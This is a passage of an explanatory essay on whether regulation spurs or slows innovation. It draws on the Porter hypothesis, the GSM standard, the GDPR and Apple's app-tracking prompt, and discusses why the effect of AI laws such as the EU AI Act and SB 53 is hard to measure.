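The idea that good rules increase innovation comes largely from Michael Porter, an economist who argued in 1991 that tough environmental standards could push companies to invent. Economists have since split his hypothesis into weaker and stronger versions. Meyers and de Streel say there is reasonable evidence that rules can redirect innovation and prompt some inventions that companies would not otherwise have made. It is more controversial to claim that rules can also make firms more productive overall, although some reviews that combine many studies suggest they can.

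Europe has examples on both sides. Nokia and Ericsson became world leaders in mobile networks in the 1990s after the EU required a single standard, GSM, which the two companies had helped develop. Carbon pricing encouraged European businesses to invest early in green technology. European lawmakers hoped the GDPR would create a thriving privacy technology industry, but it did not.

Meyers and de Streel argue that a rule can encourage innovation only if companies have a realistic alternative to develop. A carbon price works partly because companies can switch to cleaner energy. A rule that makes an activity more expensive without opening up a better way to do it only adds costs.

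They also cite research suggesting that the GDPR reduced radical innovation and shifted resources towards smaller improvements. The French labour rules had the opposite effect, discouraging minor inventions but hardly affecting major ones. Predicting the effects of one kind of rule from those of another is therefore risky.

Much of the case for AI rules rests on trust. Bradford recounts the European Commission's argument that people will refuse to use AI if they see it repeatedly endanger others or violate their rights. This is plausible, and it would mean that safety rules help the industry as a whole even if they cost each company money. She gives the example of Apple, which in 2021 began asking iPhone users whether apps could track them. Apple's advertising revenue rose, while Meta expected to lose billions of dollars a year. But Apple's decision was partly a business strategy, so the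 example is stronger evidence that privacy can be profitable than that privacy laws can be.

The app study offers some evidence against the argument from trust. Janßen and colleagues looked for signs that people preferred less intrusive apps and found none. People may care about privacy without reading the permissions an app requests, and they might look more closely at an AI system that could cause them to lose their health insurance. Still, a company that makes a safer product cannot assume customers will notice.

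### Evidence on AI laws

Evidence about AI laws themselves is much more limited. Bradford wrote in 2024 that it was too early for firm conclusions about AI regulation. In September 2026 Meyers and de Streel reported frequent criticism that the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, created disproportionate barriers for European developers. But no study appears to have isolated the effect of that law, or of SB 53, on innovation.

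Much of the debate that Bradford describes consists of forecasts. Andrew McAfee, a co-founder of MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, predicted that the Act's "expensive and time-consuming requirements" would lead to less innovation. The Commission predicted more investment, because companies would face one European law instead of up to 27 national ones. McAfee was warning about the burden of the proposed rules, while the Commission was comparing the Act with separate national laws. The Act could be worse for innovation than having no rules and still be better than having separate national laws.

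Surveys are a little more informative. One that Bradford cites asked small AI start-ups about the GDPR and found that it can hurt young companies, which often depend on data from third parties because they have few customers of their own. But that survey covered a privacy law, not rules on the safety of AI models. Surveys can also understate a rule's harm, because they miss companies that have already closed, or overstate it, because companies that dislike the rule have a reason to exaggerate.

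A better study would compare similar developers with and without a rule, but that is difficult for AI. Some companies may adapt their products worldwide to meet the EU's standard, as Bradford notes, so developers outside Europe may not be a clean comparison. Janßen and colleagues had the same problem with the GDPR. The French method of comparing firms on either side of a threshold would not work well for SB 53 either, because so few companies build the most advanced models. The EU is also phasing in the AI Act over several years, so companies may change their plans long before a duty takes effect.

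Rapid progress in AI shows that the rules in force have not stopped innovation, which supports Harris's modest claim, but not how much faster or slower progress would have been without them. High investment, like the spending forecast Vance cited in Paris, can have causes other than the rules, such as growing demand or better chips, and some of it pays for compliance. A fall in investment could likewise come from high interest rates or a shortage of electricity.

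Suppose investment in AI grows by 40% in the year after a new safety law. Without the law, it might have grown by 50% because developers would have had lower costs, or by only 20% because an accident that the law prevented would have frightened customers away. Researchers would observe only the 40% growth, so they couldn't tell from that figure alone whether the law had slowed or sped up the growth.
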